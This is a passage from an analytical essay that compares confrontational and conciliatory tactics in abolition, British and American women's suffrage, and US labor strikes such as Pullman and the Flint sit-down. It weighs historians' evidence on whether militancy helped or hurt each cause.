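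In *To the Public*, Garrison explained that a speaking tour had convinced him that opinion had to change first in the free states, especially New England. There he had found "prejudice more stubborn, and apathy more frozen" than among slaveowners. People who complained about his language usually assumed that he wanted to persuade slaveholders. His harshness is easier to defend as an attempt to rouse the North, because people who aren't paying attention may need a louder argument more than a better one.

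Garrison also predicted that posterity would prove his language had helped. *The Liberator* had a circulation of only about 3,000, and Abolition Seminar's *The Liberator* reports that three-quarters of its subscribers in 1834 were African Americans. It can't have converted many white readers directly, and it owed much of its fame to its enemies. Georgia's legislature offered $5,000 to anyone who brought Garrison to trial and conviction there, and Southern editors reprinted his articles to denounce them.

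Some evidence suggests that attacks like his also hardened support for slavery. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) reports that as Protestant activists opposed slavery more forcefully, other Protestants defended it more idealistically. Anderson's warning about shame and blame would predict this, since Garrison condemned slaveholders as well as slavery. But growing profits from cotton would also have given slaveholders a motive to find a better defense, whatever tone their critics used.

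### How keeping the peace spread the quarrel

In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society, which Garrison had helped to found, mailed well over 100,000 newspapers and pamphlets to ministers, politicians and other prominent white people in the South. On July 29, a mob broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and took the antislavery mail. The next night a crowd burned it, along with effigies of Garrison and other abolitionists.

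The city's postmaster asked Postmaster General Amos Kendall what to do with future deliveries. Kendall answered that he had no legal power to ban them, but that officials owed a higher obligation to their communities than to the law. New York's postmaster agreed to stop forwarding the pamphlets south. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary" publications from the Southern mail, but Congress refused and in 1836 made it a crime for postmasters to hold back mail unlawfully. Many Southern postmasters went on doing it. To keep the peace, officials were breaking the rules and holding back pamphlets that abolitionists had paid to mail.

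Mobs attacked abolitionists in the North too. Merchants, lawyers and politicians often led the mobs because they feared that antislavery agitation would damage trade with the South and break up the Union. In October 1835, a Boston crowd dragged Garrison through the streets with a rope around him, and the mayor put him in jail for his own safety. On the same day, a crowd broke up an antislavery convention in Utica, New York. Gerrit Smith, a rich landowner who had supported colonization, was there as an observer. He invited the delegates to meet on his estate and soon joined their cause. By 1837, mobs had destroyed three printing presses belonging to the editor Elijah Lovejoy. That year, a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed him as he defended another.

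The House of Representatives also tried to restore calm by refusing to discuss petitions against slavery. Abolitionists were petitioning Congress to end slavery in Washington, D.C. Southern members found the petitions insulting, and some wanted the House to refuse them outright. Henry Pinckney of South Carolina worked out a milder plan with Northern allies, under which the House would receive the petitions but set them aside at once, without printing, referring or discussing them. The stated purpose was "restoring tranquillity to the public mind". The House adopted this gag rule in May 1836 by 117 votes to 68, and in 1840 it began refusing to receive the petitions at all.

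Pinckney's rule was a compromise, and Southern hardliners called him a traitor for it. It failed because it settled a dispute between two groups of congressmen by taking something away from the petitioners, who had no part in the negotiations.

These measures gave white Northerners a grievance of their own. Many of them cared little about slavery, but they expected the post office to deliver the mail and Congress to accept petitions. Former president John Quincy Adams, now a congressman, had kept his distance from the abolitionists, but he spent eight years fighting the gag rule as an attack on the right of petition. His opponents twice tried to censure him. Congress received hundreds of thousands of signatures, many of them collected by women. The American Anti-Slavery Society grew from about 200 local branches in 1835 to more than 1,300 in 1838. The House dropped the rule in December 1844.

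The mobs and the gag rule helped the campaign grow in the North, but the society was already growing before them. Not everyone who defended free speech became an abolitionist, and most of the Northerners who voted against slavery's expansion in the 1850s had no plan to end it in the South. In the South, where slaveholders held power, the attempt to keep the peace did weaken the campaign. With the mail closed and critics at risk of prison or a mob, open argument against slavery almost disappeared there.

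It is also hard to say how much Garrison's tone mattered. The petitions were mostly polite, and the House gagged them anyway. Slaveholders wanted to stop discussion of slavery itself. But the furious reaction of 1835 grew out of an earlier fear that abolitionist writing would cause a slave revolt, and fiery language made that fear easier to spread.

### Douglass on struggle

Douglass set out his general theory at Canandaigua, New York, on August 3, 1857, at an anniversary celebration of British emancipation. James McCune Smith, a black physician whom Douglass admired, had objected to such celebrations. He thought paying slaveholders betrayed principle, and he feared black Americans would learn to expect freedom as a gift. He would have preferred to honor Nat Turner, who led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831.

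In *The Significance of Emancipation in the West Indies*, Douglass said that "if there is no struggle there is no progress" and that "power concedes nothing without a demand". He reasoned that rulers impose as much injustice as people will quietly accept, and that the injustice continues until people resist it "with either words or blows, or with both". He said that people who say they favor freedom but dislike agitation want crops without plowing.

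Douglass drew part of his evidence from the resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act, which obliged Northerners to help return people who had escaped slavery. Congress had passed it as part of the Compromise of 1850, another attempt to calm the country. At Christiana, Pennsylvania, in 1851, black residents led by William Parker fought off a slaveholder's party and killed the slaveholder. Douglass believed that without such resistance, slave catchers would have hunted people in the North as freely as in the South.

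He scorned the idea that bad manners offended slaveholders. He mockingly called them "models of taste" for whom "propriety is every thing; honesty, nothing". He had in mind Senator Charles Sumner, whom a Southern congressman had beaten unconscious in the Senate the year before over a speech against slavery.

Douglass was more measured about Britain than his famous lines suggest. He said the government had acted mainly from philanthropy, and he claimed only "a share of the credit" for the slaves. He argued that Wilberforce had shown that slavery was wrong and the rebels had shown that it was also dangerous. Leon-Ablan's results fit that account. In another speech on British emancipation, which the Frederick Douglass Papers Project has published, Douglass was glad that slavery there had fallen to "truth and love" and not to "carnal weapons".

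Douglass's general claim is hard to refute because he allowed the struggle to be moral, physical or both. A courteous petition counts as a demand, so the British campaign supports him even if the revolts made no difference. But if his theory is read this broadly, it gives no reason to prefer an insult or a riot to a petition.

His narrower claim, that Virginia was never closer to emancipation than during Turner's revolt, is half right. Turner's followers killed about 55 white people, and a few months later the Virginia legislature seriously debated ending slavery. It then voted 73 to 58 not to act, and it tightened the laws against black preachers and religious meetings. The Jamaican revolt had a better result partly because the planters there did not control the Parliament that decided the question, while Virginia's slaveholders were voting on their own property. A revolt can make slavery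 harder to maintain, but slaveholders may still respond with more repression.

### Why Anderson thinks argument needs contention

In the lecture "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress", Anderson asks what the same history reveals about moral knowledge. The lecture opens with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious, yet he felt no scruples about buying, torturing and killing people until the abolitionist movement challenged the slave trade, according to the summary of Anderson's account in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*.

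Anderson attributes such blindness to power. People who can enforce their wishes on others come to confuse what they want with what is right. Argument alone can't correct them, because they also distort arguments to suit themselves. Slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule, for example, but took it to mean that they should treat slaves kindly, not free them.

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson defines contention as practices in which people complain about rules imposed on them, claim the right to change those rules, and disrupt the rules' normal operation. Contention forces the powerful to answer and also gives them information they lack. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, but many slaves escaped to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved.

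The argument about escapes is a good one, but it supports only part of the theory. Enslaved people had to resist by running away before anyone could cite their escapes. Once they had done so, though, a patient mediator could have pointed this out to a slaveholder very gently, so conveying the information did not require harsh words from allies of the enslaved.

Anderson's other corrective is "experiments in living", which means trying out new ways of living. Emancipation was one such experiment, and power also distorted how people interpreted its results. As Tam recounts the argument, white observers saw freed people growing their own food and refusing long hours on sugar estates, and concluded that they were lazy, although free farmers elsewhere did the same. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, therefore holds that a society is more likely to correct its biases if everyone affected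 helps to design and interpret the experiment.

Britain may not fit this account well. Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, and Tam notes that speaking out against a social norm is different from coming to reject it. Tam also points out that defenders of the slave trade in Parliament mostly avoided moral arguments and talked about British commerce. If they already suspected that the trade was wrong, they did not need anyone to correct their ethics. If Leon-Ablan is right, many owners accepted the settlement of 1833 because revolts had reduced the value of their slaves and the government was offering cash. Contention would then have changed what they were willing to accept, perhaps without changing their beliefs.

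That is a problem for Anderson's account of moral learning, but less of one for the claim that reform needed conflict, because the enslaved were free whether or not their former owners had learned anything. Anderson's account is strongest for bystanders, such as the British public, who had little money at stake and so could be convinced more easily.

### Was the Civil War the price of confrontation?

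The case for calm looks stronger given that an estimated 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers died in the American Civil War. The argument is that the South might have accepted something like Britain's bargain if abolitionists had been more patient.

The bargain would have been much harder to strike in the United States, where slaveholders sat in Congress, ran their own state governments and owned people valued at about $3 billion in 1860, roughly fifty times the federal government's annual revenue. In late 1861, Abraham Lincoln drafted a plan to pay Delaware to free its slaves over several years. The state had fewer than 1,800 of them, but its legislators still would not support the plan. Most congressmen from the other loyal slave states rejected his similar offer in 1862. Compensation went ahead in Washington, D.C., where Congress could impose it.

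The Colonization Society's record makes it hard to believe that slaveholders, at least in the Deep South, would have been more flexible in 1830, before the thirty years of bitter argument that preceded these refusals. The Southern states also seceded over a fairly moderate opponent of slavery. Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone where it existed and only wanted to stop it from spreading. Radical abolitionists did make that promise harder to trust, especially after John Brown's armed raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in 1859. But calmer abolitionists would not have prevented secession if slaveholders could not accept a president who opposed slavery's expansion.

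There is good evidence that confrontation ended slavery sooner in Britain, but not that slavery would never have ended without it. In the United States, the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, but historians cannot test whether William Lloyd Garrison's language brought that date forward or only made the war more likely.

Slavery ended without a war in other places. Brazil abolished it by law in 1888, though mass escapes from the plantations hastened the end. Most Northern states passed gradual abolition laws between 1780 and 1804, with far less conflict than in 1861, because slavery mattered less to their economies. Those laws usually freed only children born after a certain date, and only once they had worked for their mothers' owners into their twenties. New Jersey, which passed its law in 1804, still had eighteen slaves in the 1860 census.

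## Did militant tactics help women win the vote?

The British campaign for women's suffrage allows a closer comparison than abolition does, because two organizations pursued the same goal at the same time by different methods. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), led by Millicent Fawcett, kept to the law. The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in 1903, took "Deeds not Words" as its motto, and its members became known as suffragettes. For most of 1910 and 1911, the WSPU paused its militant acts so that Parliament could settle the question without disruption.

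### From heckling to stones

WSPU militancy began in 1905, when two members interrupted a Liberal Party meeting in Manchester to ask about votes for women. The next year the Liberal prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, told a deputation of suffrage campaigners that their case was "conclusive and irrefutable". Fawcett (1920) recalls in *The Women's Victory—and After* that he promised them nothing and advised them to go on "pestering". She disliked militancy and thought this advice had encouraged it.

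In 1908 suffragettes threw their first stones and invited the public to help them "rush" the House of Commons. The WSPU's income almost tripled that year, from £7,546 to £21,214. Bearman (2007) argues in *An Army Without Discipline?* that the WSPU's leaders began to mistake this kind of success for progress toward the vote.

Bearman analyzed more than thirty demonstrations from 1909, most of them at meetings where Liberal ministers were speaking. At first the suffragettes urged crowds to help them force their way in. From August 20 they threw stones, slates and bricks. In Birmingham two women on a roof threw slates and bricks into a crowded street and injured policemen. A WSPU organizer told a court in Manchester that her group had weighed "even the cost of human life" and decided that the protest was worth it. By then the WSPU had moved from incivility and disruption to violence. In September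 the government began force-feeding suffragettes who went on hunger strike in prison.

The WSPU's leaders said they could not restrain women who acted from conviction, and many historians have accepted that militancy began with ordinary members. Bearman identified about sixty women who took part in the demonstrations before mid-September. Twenty-seven were paid WSPU staff, and some of them went to five or more protests in different towns. He concludes that the leaders ran the campaign. He also points out that no suffragettes were in prison when the August escalation began, so it was not a response to new repression.

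Bearman partly infers from how some activists lived that the WSPU was supporting them, and even a salary does not prove that it ordered their actions. *Row erupts over suffragette tale*, in Times Higher Education, describes the public quarrel that began when he accused historians of accepting the suffragettes' own "lies, exaggerations and suppressions". But his main finding fits what happened next, in January 1910, when Pankhurst called a halt to militancy and her members obeyed. The government was therefore dealing with someone who could keep a truce.

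### What the truce bought

Henry Brailsford, a journalist, proposed a committee of MPs from all parties to find a bill that every suffragist in the Commons could support. The committee settled on the Conciliation Bill, which would give the vote to about a million women householders. The bill was much narrower than many campaigners wanted, and some Liberals feared that the new voters would mostly be Conservatives.

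The suffragettes gave up disruption and supporters of a wider franchise put up with a limited bill, in return for debates and promises. In July 1910 the bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, with a majority of 110, but the government gave it no more time that year. On November 18, about 300 women marched to Parliament in protest, and police and male bystanders beat them and sexually assaulted some. The WSPU broke windows over the next few days, then resumed the truce after Prime Minister H. H. Asquith promised time for a bill in the next Parliament.

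A new version passed by 167 votes in May 1911. Asquith confirmed in writing that the government would give the bill a week of debate in 1912. Then, on November 7, he announced a different bill, which would give more men the vote and which MPs could amend to include women. Fawcett and other campaigners asked whether the government would accept such an amendment and defend it to the end, and he answered "Certainly". Less than four weeks later he told a group of anti-suffragists that votes for women would be "a political mistake of a very disastrous kind".

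The WSPU had already gone back to breaking windows. In January 1913 the Speaker of the House ruled that an amendment giving women the vote would turn Asquith's bill into a different one, and the government dropped the bill.

The bill's majority grew during the truce, which does not support the militants' fear that Parliament would forget about women if they stopped protesting. Fawcett credits the growth partly to two recent elections, which had brought MPs into contact with their voters. But the truce did not produce a law. The WSPU had to stop its protests at once, while Asquith did not have to do anything until a later session and could change the plan before then. Birmingham's black leaders accepted much the same deal from the merchants in 1962. A better mediator would have asked for the week of debate in 1911, when the majority was 167, before asking the suffragettes to wait another year.

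### Why the bill lost by fourteen votes

In early March 1912, suffragettes smashed hundreds of shop windows in central London. On March 28 the Commons rejected the Conciliation Bill by 222 votes to 208. *Notes and Comments* (1912), in the NUWSS newspaper The Common Cause, compared the result with the previous year's.

| Party | For, 1911 | Against, 1911 | For, 1912 | Against, 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
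| Liberal | 145 | 36 | 117 | 73 |
| Conservative (Unionist) | 53 | 43 | 63 | 114 |
| Labour | 26 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Irish Nationalist | 31 | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| Independent Irish Nationalist | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 88 | 208 | 222 |

The newspaper blamed the militants for some of these losses. It counted 25 Liberals and Conservatives who had earlier supported the bill but now voted against it to show that they would not be bullied by window-breaking. If just eight of them had voted yes, the bill would have passed.

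The Irish Nationalists could also have saved the bill. They wanted Parliament to spend its time on Home Rule, their plan for self-government in Ireland, and feared that a fight over women's suffrage would break up the cabinet that had promised Home Rule. Of the Nationalists who had previously voted yes, 11 now voted no and 23 abstained. The Spectator (1912) counted 47 Nationalist votes against the bill and said they had defeated it, but on the same page it said that window-smashing had played "a very great part".

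Thirteen Labour members were away helping with a miners' ballot. The Common Cause claimed their votes would have passed the bill, but it would still have lost by one vote according to the paper's own figures.

The largest change in the table is the jump in Conservative opposition, from 43 votes to 114. *The Common Cause* classed 96 of those 114 as convinced anti-suffragists, so most of the increase did not come from supporters whom the militants had offended. These men had a new reason to vote because Asquith had promised time to turn the bill into law, whereas earlier votes had been only gestures. *The Times* warned MPs that they could no longer play with the question.

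The window-smashing was therefore probably enough to defeat the bill, but so was Home Rule. The MPs who changed sides may also have been looking for an excuse. The Common Cause had a strong motive to blame its militant rivals, yet it called some of these MPs muddle-headed and others insincere. It also complained that the militants had made it easier for these MPs to break their pledges.

The WSPU replied that a national coal strike had just done far more damage than its window-breaking, and Parliament had responded by passing a minimum wage for miners. The Common Cause answered that the miners could wreck the whole economy and the suffragettes could not. Bearman's figures support this answer, since he estimates that the WSPU never gathered more than 300 or 400 people for a militant protest. A strike puts pressure on a government because the country needs the work, while broken windows cost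 some shopkeepers money and could be treated as a police matter.

Ministers had also given the militants reasons to go further. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill*, the Liberal Alfred Mond criticized colleagues who had jeered at suffragists for not burning down castles, as men had done before the Reform Act of 1832. Mond called the recent disorder foolish, but said that "no great movement has ever succeeded without disorder" and that Parliament had been right to pass the 1832 act despite the violence.

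### The pact with Labour

After the defeat the suffragettes turned to arson and bombs, and one bomb damaged a house being built for David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer. In May 1913 the Commons rejected another bill by 266 votes to 219. *Suffrage Bill Is Rejected*, a newspaper report of the vote, blamed the result on more than fifty Irish Nationalists.

The NUWSS instead made a pact with Labour. Its members were mostly Liberals, but in 1912 it set up an Election Fighting Fund to help Labour candidates, often against Liberals. Teele (2014), in *Ordinary Democratization*, argues from archival records that this pact was key to the vote women won in 1918. Labour was poor, and the NUWSS had money and organizers in hundreds of branches. In exchange, the NUWSS wanted a commitment that would last if Labour ever gained power. In January 1913, Labour's conference told its MPs to oppose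 any franchise bill that left women out.

The pact brought results during the First World War, when Arthur Henderson, who had helped to design it, became the first Labour politician in a British cabinet. The government had to rewrite the election laws because many soldiers would otherwise have been unable to register. Teele (2015) recounts in *Militancy shines on the big screen* that Henderson lobbied for women from the start and threatened to resign if the bill excluded them. In 1918 the Representation of the People Act gave the vote to more than eight million women, far more than the Conciliation Bill would have.

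Women's war work, which many people credit instead of militancy, was neither sufficient nor always necessary for winning the vote. Teele notes that American women after the Civil War, British women after the Boer War and French women after the First World War all argued that their war work had earned them the vote and lost, while women in several neutral countries won it without that argument. War work may still have helped in Britain by giving old opponents a respectable reason to change their minds.

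It is harder to show that the pact changed Henderson's behavior. Fawcett's memoir describes him introducing a deputation to Asquith in November 1911, before the pact existed, and pressing the prime minister about women, so he might have fought for them in 1916 anyway. The Commons approved the women's clause in June 1917 by 385 votes to 55, so the reform may not have needed his threat by then. The threat may have mattered more when the government was deciding what to put in the bill.

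Teele's *What the movie Suffragette doesn't tell you*, published by Good Authority, also credits the militants with bringing the cause much-needed attention and teaching the NUWSS how little politicians' pledges were worth. Holton (1980), in *Feminism and Democracy*, likewise judges the Labour alliance far more important than the WSPU's violence of 1912–14, but argues that the two wings shaped each other. Even if the window-breaking helped to kill the Conciliation Bill, it also helped to push Fawcett's Liberals into the alliance that Teele thinks won the vote.

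The NUWSS used polite letters and legal donations to threaten Liberal politicians with the loss of their seats. A tool that lowered hostility would have changed little in this campaign, but a mediator seeking agreement between the NUWSS and the Liberals might have discouraged the NUWSS's pact with Labour.

### The second truce and the missing evidence

When war broke out in August 1914, the government released the suffragette prisoners and the WSPU suspended militancy. Women won the vote during this truce. Asquith, who changed sides in 1917, said that nobody could now accuse Parliament of giving in to violence, which suggests that the end of the attacks made the change easier for him. But ministers also knew that the attacks might start again after the war if women got nothing. The reform's timing is consistent with either the truce or the threat of renewed attacks having helped, and the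 government and the electoral law had also changed by then.

The best argument for militancy is that it drew attention to the cause. The Open University's *Reflecting on the militant actions of the suffragettes* argues that the WSPU kept the issue at the center of national debate and stopped opponents from dismissing it, though it may also have let the authorities treat suffrage as a problem of public order. The debates of 1912 contain some evidence that quieter campaigning struggled to get attention. The Liberal MP Theodore Taylor said he had presented a petition from 29,000 women in Lancashire and Cheshire nine or ten years before, and complained that newspapers ignored such quiet work and printed whatever was sensational. After the bill's defeat, the *Westminster Gazette* advised suffragists to do the quiet, hard work that every cause needs, even though *The Common Cause* had been publishing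 long lists of NUWSS meetings every week for three years.

The attention that militant tactics attracted may have helped the campaign early on and hurt it later. Heckling in 1905 alerted people to a cause that many had been ignoring. By 1912 the Commons had voted for women's suffrage several times, and the campaign needed a hostile prime minister to find time for a bill. More publicity did little to bring that about, and the arson gave him a better excuse to refuse.

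Historians could test these claims by comparing how votes changed among MPs from constituencies with militant attacks and MPs from constituencies with mainly NUWSS meetings. The private letters of the 25 switchers might show whether they were angry about the window-smashing or wanted an excuse to switch. Cabinet papers from 1916 and 1917 might show whether ministers worried more about Henderson's resignation or a return to arson.

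Little of the research on this question is quantitative. The Economic History Society's *Militantism and Non-Violence in the Women's Suffrage Movement* (2025) describes a project by the economist Valeria Rueda, intended as the first quantitative comparison of militant and non-violent tactics. Rueda plans to collect every meeting that the WSPU and NUWSS advertised in their weekly newspapers between 1910 and 1914, identify which led to unrest, and measure how local newspapers covered women's issues afterward. The society announced the project in December 2025, and no results seem to have appeared in the year since.

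The period is well chosen because it includes both the truce and the arson. But suffragettes did not advertise their arson in advance, so Rueda will need another source for it. News coverage also measures attention better than support. A newspaper could write about women's suffrage every week because its readers were furious.

A related study by Rueda has produced results, but only about peaceful protest. In the summer of 1913, the NUWSS organized the Pilgrimage, in which women marched to London from all over the country. *Activism and the Electoral Participation of Women* (Morgan-Collins and Rueda, 2025) compared changes in voter registration near the routes with changes farther away. More women near the routes registered for local elections, in which some women could already vote. A peaceful march could therefore mobilize other women. The study did not measure whether the march persuaded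 any MPs, or whether a militant protest would have mobilized more or fewer women.

### The pickets and President Wilson

Some American suffragists learned their methods from the WSPU. Bearman describes Lucy Burns trying to rush a Liberal meeting in Northampton in 1909, the same year that prison doctors in London force-fed her friend Alice Paul. Back in the United States, the two women led what became the National Woman's Party. The much larger National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), under Carrie Chapman Catt, preferred lobbying and state campaigns. According to Good Authority, Catt's "Winning Plan" was to win voting rights in enough states to make a constitutional amendment possible.

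In January 1917 the National Woman's Party began picketing the White House. The women stood silently with banners asking President Woodrow Wilson how long they must wait for liberty. This was far milder than the WSPU's tactics since 1908, but the banners became harsher after the United States entered the war in April. One called the president "Kaiser Wilson", and onlookers tore down banners and attacked the women holding them. Police arrested the pickets for obstructing traffic, and judges sent many of them to jail. Guards at a Virginia workhouse beat some of them in November, and doctors force-fed Paul and others who went on hunger strike. Catt condemned the picketing and kept up friendly contact with Wilson.

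| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1915 | Wilson votes for women's suffrage in a New Jersey referendum but says that each state should decide |
| September 1916 | He tells NAWSA's convention that its cause will win, without backing a federal amendment |
| January 1917 | Picketing begins |
| June 1917 | Police start arresting pickets |
| November 6, 1917 | New York's voters approve women's suffrage |
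| Late November 1917 | Authorities release Paul and the other hunger strikers |
| January 9, 1918 | Wilson endorses the federal amendment |
| January 10, 1918 | The House passes it by 274 votes to 136 |
| September 30, 1918 | Wilson asks the Senate to pass it as a war measure, and it falls two votes short the next day |
| June 1919 | The Senate passes it |
| August 1920 | The states complete ratification |

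The hunger strikes may not explain why Wilson endorsed the amendment. He did so about six weeks after the strikers left jail, but also only nine weeks after New York, the state with the most seats in the House, voted for women's suffrage. He had been moving toward women's suffrage before the first picket arrived, and the war had given him a new argument for it. He told the Senate in 1918 that intemperate agitators did not influence him, though he would probably have said that even if they had.

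The two organizations may have helped each other. If the pickets embarrassed Wilson, Catt offered him a respectable group to reward, which would be a positive radical flank effect. But the pickets might also have delayed his endorsement of the amendment by making him worry about seeming to give in. Wilson's private letters from the autumn of 1917 could help distinguish these possibilities. So could a comparison with the House vote of January 1915, when the amendment lost 204 to 174. If most of the new support came from states where women had since won the vote, Catt's plan deserves most of the credit. If support grew just as much elsewhere, the pickets and the war are better explanations.

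Wilson's change of position was not enough to get the amendment through the Senate. It also took the elections of November 1918, in which NAWSA, the law-abiding organization, campaigned against four Senate candidates who opposed suffrage and helped defeat two of them.

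## What did strikes win for workers, and what did mediation change?

In 1912 the suffragettes envied Britain's miners, who could cut off the country's coal by stopping work. During a strike, workers lose wages and their employer loses the revenue from their work, until one side would rather settle than lose another week's income.

Strikes puzzle economists because both sides lose money before reaching terms they could have agreed on at the start. *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity* (Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, 2026) summarizes one explanation, that workers don't know how much their employer can afford. Any company can say it can't pay more, but a profitable one loses more each day it is closed, so a company that holds out through a long strike is more likely to be telling the truth.

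A mediator can sometimes help a company and its workers reach a deal without a strike. Suppose the company pays $20 an hour and would go up to $22 to avoid a strike, while its workers would strike over anything less than $21. Neither side wants to reveal its limit, but a mediator who talks to each in private can discover that any wage between $21 and $22 would satisfy both. If the workers have no way to strike, however, the company may see no reason to go above $20. The mediator can still clear up misunderstandings, but may not find a raise the company would accept.

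### Pullman and the injunction

The Pullman company, which made railroad sleeping cars, cut wages by about a quarter during the depression of the 1890s but did not lower rents in the company town near Chicago where many of its workers lived. The workers struck in May 1894. Their union, the American Railway Union, proposed arbitration, in which an outsider decides the terms, but the company replied that there was nothing to arbitrate. In late June, railroad workers across much of the country began refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars.

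A federal court then ordered the union's leaders to stop directing the boycott, and President Grover Cleveland sent soldiers to Chicago over the objections of the governor of Illinois. About thirty people died in the violence. The authorities restored order and the boycott collapsed, but the wage cut stood. The union's president, Eugene V. Debs, went to jail, and the company made returning workers give up the union.

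Debs blamed the courts more than the soldiers. *Death by Lethal Injunction*, LeRoy and Johnson's 2001 history of court orders against strikes, quotes his testimony that judges broke the strike by restraining the union's officers "from discharging our duties". He probably underestimated the role of the army, which got the trains moving, but the court order did remove the people who could have kept the boycott disciplined or negotiated an end to it.

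Judges kept issuing such orders for decades, sometimes against strikers who were merely hostile. In 1932, Connecticut's highest court upheld an injunction against 25 strikers who had picketed without violence but had given other workers "black and threatening looks". The court reasoned that picketing almost inevitably leads to intimidation, so "peaceable picketing" was a contradiction. That same year, Congress barred federal judges from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes.

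### Two ways to prevent a strike

In March 1934, auto workers in Flint, Michigan, and other cities were ready to strike for recognition of their unions. President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded the union leaders to wait and then brokered a settlement. It set up a board to hear complaints about unfair firings, but it let the companies keep dealing with employee groups they controlled. The strike never happened, and disillusioned workers left the unions in large numbers.

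Senator Robert Wagner proposed a different way to get industrial peace, which was to give workers more bargaining power. He told Congress there was no real freedom of contract when "a single workman, with only his job between his family and ruin" bargained with an organization of thousands. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) required employers to bargain with the union their workers chose. Its opening section stated that employers caused strikes and unrest by refusing to bargain, and that protecting the right to organize would remove a source of conflict. The Act also protected the right to strike, but Wagner expected workers to strike less once they had enough power to get an answer without striking.

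### Forty-four days in Flint

General Motors (GM) still did not recognize the United Automobile Workers (UAW) at the end of 1936. Like many companies, it expected the Supreme Court to strike down the Wagner Act. The average auto worker took home about $900 in 1935, when the government put the minimum income for a family of four at $1,600, according to Georgetown University's *The Flint, Michigan, Sit-Down Strike (1936-37)*. GM spent $839,000 on detective work in 1934 alone.

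On the morning of December 30, 1936, fewer than fifty workers sat down on the production line at GM's Fisher Body Plant Number 2 in Flint. By 10 p.m. another sit-down had closed Plant Number 1, according to EBSCO's *Flint Sit-Down Strike of 1936-1937*. LAWCHA's *Remembering the Flint Sit-Down Strike* (2015) lists the workers' complaints as cuts in pay and jobs, heavier workloads and the harassment of union organizers.

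By staying inside the plant, the strikers kept management from bringing in replacement workers, as the Michigan Supreme Court Learning Center's *Flint Sit-Down Strike* (2024) explains. Replacement workers had defeated many earlier strikes. The police also could not easily attack the strikers without endangering GM's machinery.

The occupation was trespassing, and GM quickly got an injunction from a local judge, Edward Black. The union then revealed that Black owned more than 3,000 shares of GM stock. Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, would not enforce the order, according to Bunk's *Organized Labor Took a Huge Step Forward When GM Workers Sat Down*. On January 11, GM shut off the heat at Plant Number 2, and police armed with tear gas tried to keep food out. Strikers drove them off with fire hoses and car parts. The fight injured 16 workers and 11 policemen.

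Murphy sent in the National Guard to keep the two sides apart, and he refused to let it evict anyone. He also told GM to turn the heat back on and had the state's welfare department provide food aid.

He nearly had a settlement within days. Under a truce announced in mid-January, the union would leave the plants and GM would then negotiate. Strikers had already left plants in other cities when the union learned that GM had also agreed to bargain with the Flint Alliance, an anti-strike group. The men in Flint stayed in the plants, and GM called off the talks. If they had left a day or two earlier, they would have given up their leverage in return for only a meeting.

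On February 1, union leaders spread a rumor that they were about to seize one Chevrolet plant. When company police rushed there, workers took another, Chevrolet Number 4, which made the engines. Virginia Tech's *Which Side Are You On?* calls that plant the most important single unit in GM's Flint complex. A second judge ordered the strikers out of the Fisher plants, but they refused to leave. GM's production had fallen from about 50,000 cars in December to almost none.

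According to *This Day in Labor History* (2012), GM's leaders would not sit in the same room as the UAW, so Governor Murphy carried proposals between them. He also warned the union's chief negotiator, John L. Lewis, that he could not ignore the court order forever. On February 11, GM agreed to recognize the UAW as the bargaining agent for its own members, take the strikers back and drop its lawsuits. The union had wanted to represent every worker, but GM promised only that for six months it would not bargain with a rival group in the plants that had struck unless Murphy approved. GM made this promise in a letter to Murphy, so it did not have to make it to the union.

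Murphy was a skilled mediator, but so was Roosevelt in 1934, when the same company conceded much less. By 1937 the workers had stopped production, and Murphy prevented bloodshed without ending the stoppage. He acted much like a de-escalator that tries to prevent only violence. A mediator who tried to reduce all conflict would have asked the strikers to leave as a gesture of good faith.

UAW membership surged and other automakers soon followed GM, according to *February 11, 1937*, although Ford held out until 1941. The strikers had to help enforce the Wagner Act, because GM had ignored it for a year and a half. The Supreme Court then helped the strikers by upholding the act in April 1937. On Memorial Day that year, Chicago police fired on a march of striking steelworkers and killed ten people. The steelworkers lost the strike, but the labor board eventually made their employer, Republic Steel,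 rehire strikers, and the company signed a contract in 1942.

### What the public and the Supreme Court thought of sit-downs

Americans liked unions much better than they liked sit-down strikes. In Gallup's first poll on unions, in 1936, 72% of respondents approved of them. Early in 1937, after sit-down strikes had spread, about two-thirds of people with an opinion told Gallup that such strikes should be illegal. GM gave in despite this opposition because it needed engines.

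The unpopularity later hurt Murphy, whose opponents attacked him for tolerating lawbreakers, and he lost the governorship in 1938. The following year, the Supreme Court ruled on a case involving Fansteel, a metals company near Chicago that had planted a spy in its workers' union and refused to bargain. Workers had occupied two of its buildings in February 1937, and Fansteel had fired them. The labor board had ordered the company to take them back because it had broken the Wagner Act first. The Court rejected that order, calling the occupation "a high-handed proceeding without shadow of legal right".

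*Fansteel* mattered more because the Court had ruled a year earlier, in *Mackay Radio*, that employers could hire permanent replacements for strikers. Workers had sat down inside factories largely to stop employers from replacing them, and now they could be fired for doing so. An assistant that refused to help anyone break the law would have reached the same result as the Court in *Fansteel*. But it could not have made GM negotiate in 1936, when the company was itself disregarding the law.

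### Did protected bargaining bring peace?

Strikes increased at first. Their number more than doubled between 1936 and 1937, and in 1946 about 4.6 million workers went on strike, more than in any earlier year.

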